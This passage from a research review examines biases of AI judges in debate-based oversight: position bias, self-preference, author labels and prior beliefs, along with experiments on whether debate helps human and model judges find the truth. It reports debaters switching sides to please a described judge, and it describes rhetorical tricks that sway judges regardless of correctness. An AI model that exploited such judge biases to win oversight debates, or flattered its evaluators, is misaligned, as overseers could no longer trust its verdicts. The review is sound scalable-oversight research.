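The models didn't always choose to defend their beliefs, though. In some trials, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a debater as someone likely to disagree with it, then let the debater pick its side. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, which they rarely did without a description of the judge.

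In a separate test, GPT-5-chat compared single arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed. This time the result was the opposite, and GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These arguments also tended to attack the opponent more.

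Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer and more elaborate stories, though they add that the analogy may not apply to AI systems. A simpler explanation involves no lying. The case for refusing a bribe is obvious, so a debater can make it by stating the principle, but a debater who argues for taking one needs examples, evidence and a reply to the obvious objection, all of which could raise the argument's scores for relevance and support. If these arguments were also longer, length bias could have raised their scores too.

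That explains the higher ratings but not the lost debates, which the debate judge's own beliefs could explain. The four debaters often followed the same moral norms, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may well share them. A debater arguing for its own belief would then usually be arguing for the judge's belief too. The verdicts are consistent with this. For each question in the main format, the judge gave its more common verdict in an average of 84.5% of the 24 trials, even though the debaters and the order changed. Random verdicts would average about 58%. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's beliefs played a substantial role.

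But a judge with no beliefs of its own might be just as consistent if one side of each question is easier to defend, as it surely is with bribery. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between debaters fair, but it doesn't separate the effect of believing a position from the effect of having the better case. Separating them would require comparing how well two debaters who disagree on a question argue for the same side of it. Carro and colleagues also didn't measure the beliefs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), did measure the beliefs of other judges, and some of them changed their minds after a debate.

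The wording of the question may also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which position was right, which invites a judge to use its own beliefs. GPT-5-chat was asked which argument was clearer or had more evidence. If it shared the debaters' moral views, it repeatedly chose the argument for the side it disagreed with, which would be the opposite of prior-belief bias. But the judges were different models, and one read whole debates while the other read single arguments, so the wording is only one possible explanation for the difference. It would be easy to test by asking the same judge both questions about the same arguments.

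## Order of presentation and authorship

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the two arguments and on who wrote them.

### Position bias and instability

Suppose a judge must pick a winner and reads each pair in both orders. If it doesn't pick the same argument both times, it has picked either the one shown first both times or the one shown last both times. Let *F* be the share of pairs on which it always picks the first position and *L* the share on which it always picks the last. Its flip rate is *F* + *L*. Across all its verdicts, the first position wins a share of

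1/2 + (*F* − *L*)/2.

A judge has a position bias if *F* and *L* clearly differ. If both are 30%, the judge is unstable, changing its verdict on 60% of pairs, but it favours neither position on average because the first wins exactly half the time.

Many published figures measure only position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far the first position's share of wins is from one half, which is 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The first two judges have almost no position bias, but these figures don't measure how often their verdicts change when the order is swapped.

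### Reversing the parties in legal cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials in which GPT-4o argued against GPT-5.1, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments. The verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows five of the 20 judges. Its last column shows how often each judge returned its most common verdict on a case when it saw no arguments.

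| Judge | Verdict changed on reversal | Verdicts for the party shown first | Most common verdict, no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 23.3% | 40.9% | 90% |
| Mistral Small | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

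GPT-5-nano and Mistral Small are both unreliable. GPT-5-nano's flips split almost evenly, with 35 toward the first party and 32 toward the second, while nearly all of Mistral Small's flips went toward the second party.

Suttle and Lillis count eight judges with a significant preference for one position, but their table shows no preference for one of the eight, Gemini, so the published results support only seven. Their test is also too weak because it includes the pairs on which the judge was consistent, and these always give each position one win. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly misses significance on their test, yet in 18 of the 21 pairs where its verdict flipped when the order was swapped, it favored the second party. This would happen less than once in 500 tries if the direction were random. Testing only the flips gives about 12 judges with a significant preference.

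Some verdicts would have changed even without the reversal, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found such changes even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. If a judge gives its most common verdict with probability *c*, two runs will disagree at most 2*c*(1 − *c*) of the time. This limit is about 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below its 18% flip rate, so the order clearly affects its verdicts. The limit is about 15% for Gemini, so randomness could account for all of its flips, as it could for four other judges, including Gemini with less reasoning.

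The trials without arguments are an imperfect baseline. Two competing arguments may make a close case harder to decide, so a judge could change its verdict more often even if the order stayed the same. Running the original prompt twice would have been a better control.

### What determines the direction

The layout of the prompt can reverse a judge's position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles after making the summaries nearly equal in length. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came last on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it picked the first on 7% of pairs and the last on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and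 layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Other biases seem to come from the judge model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 was sensitive to order on 908 pairs. It chose the last position in both orders on 794 of them and the first position in both orders on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was sensitive to order on only 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the last position. Claude Haiku 4.5 also leaned toward the second party in the legal trial.

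The direction of position bias can also vary from question to question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found no significant overall position bias in GPT-4.1-mini but significant order effects on 24 of 29 questions. Subtracting the average bias from such a judge's results would not correct these effects.

A judge may choose by position when it can't find a difference in quality. The Gemma results fit this explanation, since those judges flipped most often on pairs where people barely preferred one argument. Zarei and colleagues also favour it, although the summaries in the pairs that flipped were hardly more alike than those in the stable pairs (average similarity 0.876 against 0.868). That comparison is a weak test because two summaries can have similar content but differ in quality.

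### Speaking last in a debate

In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying and has the last word. Carro and colleagues ran 290 sequential debates for each of six pairs of models. Without any advantage, the second debater should win about 145 of the 290. It won significantly more than that for every pair except o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Carro and colleagues attribute the second debater's more frequent wins to a bias in the judge. But the second debater may have deserved to win more often, because it had an extra speech to answer and its opponent could not reply to its last one. The experimenters couldn't swap the speeches to check, since a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

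Another possible cause is how the debaters got their sides. The debater that spoke first also chose its side, and often argued against its own belief to suit the judge described to it. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no instruction to hold the described views. If Haiku shared the debaters' beliefs, the second debater was often defending the side that Haiku already accepted. Having each model open one of the two debates doesn't remove this problem, because the opening debater always chose its side.

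Older experiments also found an advantage for the last speaker. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, gave models debates from a public website, selected so that the last speaker had won the audience vote in half of them. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker in 64% of debates. It also favoured whichever side the prompt listed second when asking for the winner. GPT-4 showed both tendencies. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates among four teams and chose the team that spoke last in 56 of 66 verdicts. Human audiences may also favour the last speaker. On the website, the side opposing the motion usually spoke last, and it won 55% to 63% of the debates before Liu and colleagues balanced the sample.

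### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a tie when the verdict changes with the order. Suppose Boris and Clara each write one letter on each of 100 local questions. On 40 questions the judge picks whichever letter comes first. On the other 60 it judges by content, preferring Boris's letter 45 times and Clara's 15 times. Boris wins 85 of the 100 if his letter always comes first and 45 if Clara's does. When every pair is judged in both orders, Boris gets 45 wins and Clara 15, with 40 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, Boris scores 65%.

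Neither writer now gains from being first, but the method can't recover which letter the judge would have preferred on the 40 tied questions. Dropping the ties gives Boris a score of 75%, which is right if his letters are better on those questions as often as on the rest. In that case, counting the ties understates his lead. If the letters on the tied questions were equally good, 75% is too high.

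A judge that picks the same argument in both orders hasn't necessarily weighed the two, since a judge choosing at random would do so half the time.

A flip also doesn't show that the judge does worse in one order than the other. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when one of two answers is correct, a judge that flips is right once and wrong once, whichever order comes first. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict flips from a judge's internal activations after a single reading. For all four judges, the classifiers predicted flips better than other information from that reading did, including the verdict. Such a predictor might reduce the need to judge everything twice.

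Another option is to let the judge declare a tie itself. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to an ordinary prompt, verdicts from the two orders disagreed more often in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 declared a tie on at most one of 1,200 pairs, but the mention of ties still changed its other choices, and with the article first its disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70%.

A tie option worked better when the judge scored four criteria separately and could consult a written analysis of each summary. Together, the analyses and the tie option reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with scoring the criteria without either. But the same summary then won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and more than half were ties both times. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so it is unclear how many of those ties were correct.

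Scoring texts with a rubric introduces another order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Debates can avoid the last-word problem if both debaters write each round's speech without seeing the other's. The judge can then read the speeches in either order. However, neither debater can answer the other's final speech. The format may also reward different skills. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o was rated well above Gemini 2.0 Flash in simultaneous debates but slightly below it in sequential ones.

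Reversing the order of two arguments can't correct a preference that depends on the text itself. A judge that favors longer arguments or its own will still favor them, because the order doesn't change an argument's length or author.

### Whether judges prefer their own text

Self-preference means rating a text higher because the judge, or a model like it, wrote it. A judge that usually picks its own text may not have this bias, because its text may be better.

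The simplest way to measure a judge's bias toward its own model family is to compare its average score for that family's answers with its average for other families' answers. *Who Judges Matters* shows how misleading this can be. Models from four families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all the answers, though no judge saw text it had written. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average score of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair.

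But the other three judges also gave high scores to Qwen's answers, averaging 0.544, compared with only 0.421 for Yi's. The right comparison is between different judges' scores for the same answers. Judges from the same family as the answering model scored Qwen's and Yi's answers 0.076 higher than the other judges did, Gemma's 0.084 higher and Llama's 0.034 higher.

These estimates may be too low. The judges flipped on 55% of pairs, and counting the flips as ties hides any family preference on those pairs. On the pairs with stable verdicts, the average gain was 0.211 instead of 0.067. However, the stable pairs are unrepresentative, and Gemma, which flipped most often, contributed far fewer of them than Qwen.

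Familiar wording may explain part of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to judges in those answers as in answers from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since good writing may also be easier to predict.

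A judge can also choose its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by checking how often the judge chooses answers from a different model of similar ability. If it chooses those just as often, lack of ability is a better explanation than self-preference. This control reduced measured self-preference by 68% to 99% on mathematics, coding, translation, instruction-following and truthfulness. A clear preference remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Qwen2.5 models favoured their own answers fairly consistently.

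Other researchers measure the quality of the answers independently of the models being tested. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses two outside models to score answers from 20 other models before those 20 judge their own work. This is much cheaper than human ratings, but any bias in the two outside models affects the measure of quality.

Results for other judges are mixed. Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b. It gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 percentage points of the other judges' estimate, while the judges differed by up to 15 points on other models' summaries. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models score image captions. All 12 favoured their own captions after adjustment for caption quality and judge strictness, and some also favoured captions from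 other models in their family. The adjusted scores are relative, so they show that the preference exists but not how many points it adds.

Self-preference therefore appears in several model families, but it isn't universal, and much of what simple comparisons detect isn't self-preference. The evidence comes mostly from chatbot answers, summaries and captions, so it is uncertain how strong self-preference is for arguments on disputed questions.

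### Labels that name the author

A judge might recognise its own style, or the prompt might tell it who wrote a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style as a clue. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a ready-made list of 200. The models didn't write stories, so all the selections drew on the same sentences. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

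The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

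An analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them also found no significant self-preference on average. But the judges varied widely, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is fair to its own work. The experiment also removed the familiar wording that may cause self-preference in ordinary text.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as their own. The selection's actual source had no significant effect.

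All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised their scores for "their own" selections and lowered them for "another model's". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably raised scores for the first group but did not reliably lower them for the second, while GPT-5.5 reliably lowered scores for the second but did not reliably raise them for the first. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more when the label named another model.

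The effect was weaker and less uniform for full-length research proposals, which are closer to arguments. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A prompt that asks a model to assess "your answer" also labels the answer as the model's own, even if the model would not have recognised it.

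## Whether debate leads a judge to the correct answer

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their proposal, AI safety via debate, rests on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a debater has the best chance of winning by arguing honestly for the true answer. The biases described so far all threaten this premise, because each can decide a debate regardless of who is right.

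### What the premise requires of the judge

In the museum example, Boris argues that visits have risen and cites the counter at the door. An opponent who knows that the counter double-counts visitors can say so in one sentence, and Boris then has to invent evidence that it works or give up his best argument. Debate is supposed to favor the truth in this way. But this helps only if the council understands why double counting matters and gives that more weight than how well Boris writes or its own opinion about admission charges. If nobody on the council can inspect the counter, it has only one resident's word against another's.

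In the terms of the Bradley–Terry model, the true side's lead has two parts, so that

P(true side wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*t* + *r*)),

where *t* is how much being right is worth with this judge, and *r* is everything else, such as order, length, style and what the judge already believed. If the debaters are equally skilled and chance decides who defends what, *r* averages about zero, and the true side wins more than half the time as long as *t* is positive. A biased judge can therefore still be useful. The method fails if *t* is zero or negative, or if a liar can gain more from the judge's biases than an honest debater can.

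### Results from 2024

Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters quoted passages to the judge, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Debate helped both human and model judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

In the same year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder comparison. Debate clearly beat the lone judge only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

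This suggests that much of the early success came from debaters passing on information rather than judges distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its side. In consultancy, where the adviser has no opponent, the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or wrong answer. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was much better at noticing wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. The models in these experiments are now very old.

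### People who change their minds

Carro and colleagues, who had earlier studied debaters' beliefs, studied judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerns US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable.

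Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Neither saw the other's speech until the round ended. In the supersonic debate, one cited Concorde's commercial service from 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

The experiments used 507 people. Each first chose between two general claims, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built one. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between the specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The table leaves out one group, whose second question was about a different statement. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

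| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |

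Consultants changed people's minds to the correct answer about as often as to a wrong one. Debates corrected about 35% of the people who had been wrong and misled about 16% of those who had been right. Consultancy also raised people's confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, without making them more accurate.

Of the three debate groups, only the one with 92 people improved significantly when analysed alone. Its accuracy began well below 50% and ended at 57.6%, and guessing would produce a score that high about one time in eleven. The evidence is stronger when the three groups are combined. Accuracy among all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is hard to explain by luck. Being right therefore gave a side a small advantage with these human judges, a lead of about 0.35 by the formula above if other influences roughly cancelled out.

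People who started with the wrong general belief gained the most. In the debate-only group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement. Confidence after the debate helped indicate whether a judgment was correct. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments reached that level.

The group left out of the table read a debate on one statement, then answered a question about another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as the people who answered the question that had been debated. With 89 people in the group, this was not significantly better than chance. If the result held up, it would mean that people learned something about the topic rather than just which debater to believe.

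The answer key is also somewhat uncertain, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but had no experts check them. A careful reader could dispute one general claim they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

### Model judges of the same debates

Models made more than 75,000 further judgments. Some judges had no instructions about what to believe, while others had prompts that assigned them a true or false general belief, to imitate people who start out right or wrong. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement before and after the debate.

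| Judge | No assigned belief: before | After | Assigned a false belief: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 11.3% | 17.5% |
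| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 44.7% | 13.5% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly and only Gemma got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell 6.3 points in debate, just short of significance (p = 0.068). It fell significantly under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, but its final accuracy was about the same after debate and consultancy.

Every large model was more accurate than the people both before and after the debate, because it already knew most of the facts, so these results don't show that people are better judges. A judge that starts at 93% accuracy has much less to learn from six short speeches than a person who has never heard of the topic. Debate matters most for questions that a judge can't answer alone, and this set contains few of those for a large model.

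The smaller models lost accuracy mostly because of the order of the speeches. With no assigned belief, Llama chose the true statement 83% of the time when the statement's defender spoke first and 42% when the defender spoke second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Debate is unlikely to help judges like these, because the order of the speeches affects their choices more than the arguments do.

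Assigning a false belief was meant to make the models more like mistaken people, but the results are hard to interpret. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. When GPT-5.2's score fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, the debate may have misled it, or reading arguments for the assigned belief may have helped it play the role better. The people weren't playing a role, so the fairest comparison with the models is the one without assigned beliefs, where the models had the least room to improve.

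### Votes and discussions among judges

If one judge is only slightly better than chance, several may do better together. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The latter figure was the highest final accuracy of any arrangement with human judges.

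Most of this gain is simple arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

When *p* is near one half, each point of individual improvement adds about 1.5 points to the majority's accuracy. The people in these groups improved by 13 points on average, so the formula predicts a gain of about 19.5 points, and the observed gain was 19.4. A majority vote therefore amplifies the debate's effect on individual accuracy, whether good or bad. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority did, but it was also two groups ahead before the debate.

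Discussing the debate did not make people better at judging it. After reading it, 127 people talked it over in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. Song and colleagues found much the same when model judges conferred about essays.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned a true belief and others a false one. Copies in the minority changed their answers far more often than copies in the majority (25.1% against 8.2% in panels of three). Requiring the panel to agree made this worse and lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

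In these uniform panels, outvoted copies with the true belief dropped the right answer more often (25.8% of the time) than outvoted copies with the false belief adopted it (17.7%). In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. If the difference is real, it counts directly against the premise that the truth is easier to defend. But a direct test for the panels of three found no significant difference, even before correction for multiple tests (p = 0.14). Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that copies with the false belief may have held it more firmly.

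The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five different models and gave each one an invented identity. In mixed panels of seven, outvoted judges dropped the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The variety of viewpoints may not explain this improvement, because assigning false beliefs to judges was also less effective in these panels. That alone may have made the mistaken judges easier to persuade.

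Another way to combine opinions is to score the arguments instead of counting votes. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, had GPT-5-mini rate the arguments of a group of models on eight criteria, such as whether the premises were sufficient, and favour the answer with the best average score. With three copies of the small model Phi-4, this reached 67.2% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 5.2 points more than the best other decision method. On questions about contracts and questions that need several steps of reasoning, the advantage was 0.2 points. GPT-5-mini is much stronger than Phi-4 and probably knew many of the answers, so this is the reverse of a weak judge supervising strong debaters. Bilgin and colleagues decide when to stop the discussion by measuring how widely the group's answers are spread, which they call "stance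 entropy".

### Rhetoric in detective stories

Debaters in the experiments so far could argue as they liked. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) changed how one debater argued to measure how much the style mattered. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the original story had suspected most. Each debate had six speeches, and the judges read only the debate, not the story.

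For each story, Liu and colleagues wrote one plain debate and sixteen altered ones, 68 in all. In an altered debate, one side used one of four techniques:

- returning again and again to a fact from its opening speech (anchoring)
- a logical fallacy, such as presenting two options as the only ones
- legal or forensic jargon
- a longer argument with an additional reason

Half of the altered debates gave the technique to the side accusing the culprit and half to the side accusing the innocent person. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for finding the culprit. It fits the equation

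ln [P(A) / P(B)] = α + β*X*,

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that a person picks side A or side B, and *X* is 1 if side A used a technique, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. A positive β means that the techniques work, whoever uses them.

The four techniques shifted verdicts toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). By technique, the estimates were 11.1 points for the longer argument, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was significant by itself, and nothing suggests that they differ. The longer argument is a doubtful example of bias because it contained another relevant reason.

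Liu and colleagues chose the debates in a way that limits what the average means. They had six model judges read every altered debate and kept it only if, compared with the plain version, at least one judge moved toward the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one and repeated the test.

The selection used no human verdicts, so it doesn't make the human result a product of chance. But the 8.6 points are the effect of versions that had already worked on a model, not the typical effect of using jargon or a fallacy. Versions that failed on the model might have had a much smaller effect on people. The selection also makes the cause uncertain, because each attempt produced new wording, and the filter would keep a version that was clearer or better argued for reasons unrelated to the technique. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to put plain arguments through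 the same filter and see whether those also gained 8.6 points.

However, the filter makes the experiment more relevant to AI safety in one respect, because training a debater to win also selects for whatever persuades its judge. The result suggests that text selected for its effect on model judges tends to persuade people as well.

A shift of 8.6 points in an otherwise even contest is a lead of about 0.35, the same as the lead from being right in Carro and colleagues' debates. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but rhetoric that only one side uses can apparently help a debater about as much as being right. If both sides used it, the effects might cancel out. Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of the same debate, so their experiment doesn't show whether these techniques would help a liar more than an honest debater.

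The judges found the culprit only about half the time. They were right in 63% of cases when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues treat this gap as a position bias, but the same side always spoke first in a given story, so the two stories in which the true accusation came first may have been easier.

The 88 people who later identified the altered side correctly had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect people from it. It's also possible that, because they identified the altered side after giving their verdict, they were quicker to call a side biased when they had just decided against it.

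### Critics for weak judges

The results are better when the second model is free to agree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model write a solution to a problem and argue for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and explained why, so neither model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. After a round of rebuttals, a weaker judge ruled on the solution. In the comparison format, the first model argued for its solution without a critic.

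The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the solutions that rightly got the label, FP those that wrongly got it, and FN those that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average for the two labels. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

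The table shows how much the critic added, in points out of 100. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of its written reasoning.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
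| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three of the five judges, mainly by making them accept fewer wrong solutions. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before, so the critic hadn't just made them more likely to reject any solution. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

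Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections rather than summarising them. In the two of five pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic to read. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the results can't show whether each one matters separately.

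The judges that improved scored within three points of their critic. They may have checked the critic's objections and found them sound, or they may have mostly trusted the critic and written out their verification after deciding to agree. The difference would matter if the critic had a reason to mislead them.

The rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When the judges that had improved read only the solution and the critic's first statement, they gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The benefit therefore comes from a second opinion rather than from the rebuttals, which are supposed to expose lies.

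### Why the two experiments disagree

Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from debate, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost 16 points. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, and that Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Opus 4.5. This explanation doesn't fit well with Elasky and colleagues' results, in which the judge was only one version behind the debaters and gained the most.

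The freedom to agree is a more likely explanation. Suppose a critic correctly classifies 85% of right solutions and 85% of wrong ones. If it objects, the odds that the solution is wrong rise by a factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, before the judge reads the objection. A debater with an assigned side always objects, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Sonnet 4 could use only the content of the speeches, and half of those came from an equally capable model arguing for something false.

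The tasks also differ in what a judge can check. A judge can trace a program step by step or test a rule against the examples in a puzzle. But it can't work out by reasoning how many quantum computers a consulting firm has forecast for 2030, which is one of the questions Carro and colleagues used. If it doesn't remember the forecast, it has to decide which debater sounds more reliable, so style and prior belief can have more influence.

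The two teams also used different baselines. Carro and colleagues compared each judge with its own answer before the debate, which is a demanding test when the judge already knows most of the facts. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a one-sided defence of the solution, which tends to make judges too willing to accept it.

Carro and colleagues come closer to testing the original premise that the truth is easier to defend, because one of their debaters always defends a falsehood as well as it can. Elasky and colleagues show that an honest reviewer helps a judge that can check the reviewer's work. Researchers could find out which difference between the two studies matters most by having debaters argue assigned sides on the programming problems and letting critics choose their own position on the statements about science. If judges still improved when a critic had to attack correct programs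 as hard as wrong ones, that would be much stronger evidence for the premise.

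## What models change when they rewrite arguments or select debating strategies

The way a model argues can change even if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. The simplest way to change it is to give the model an argument and ask for a better version. The prompt rarely defines "better", so the edits show what standard the model applies. Another way is to try many debating strategies and keep the ones that win, which shows what the judge rewards.

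### One round of rewriting

Huber and Niklaus asked six models to improve argumentative texts and compared the results with the originals on 57 metrics. They used 402 student essays, 89 very short arguments, and three successive drafts of 86 essays on self-driving cars. The main prompt named the topic, gave three examples of improvements, and told the model to improve the argument. Huber and Niklaus excluded two models whose texts were barely legible. The table shows how the strongest remaining model, a 2024 version of Llama 3.1, changed four of the five sets.

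| Change | Self-driving cars, first drafts | Self-driving cars, third drafts | Student essays | Very short arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −25% | −37% | −5% | +40% |
| Words of four to six syllables | +64% | +36% | +96% | +59% |
| Reading ease | −41% | −41% | −43% | −44% |
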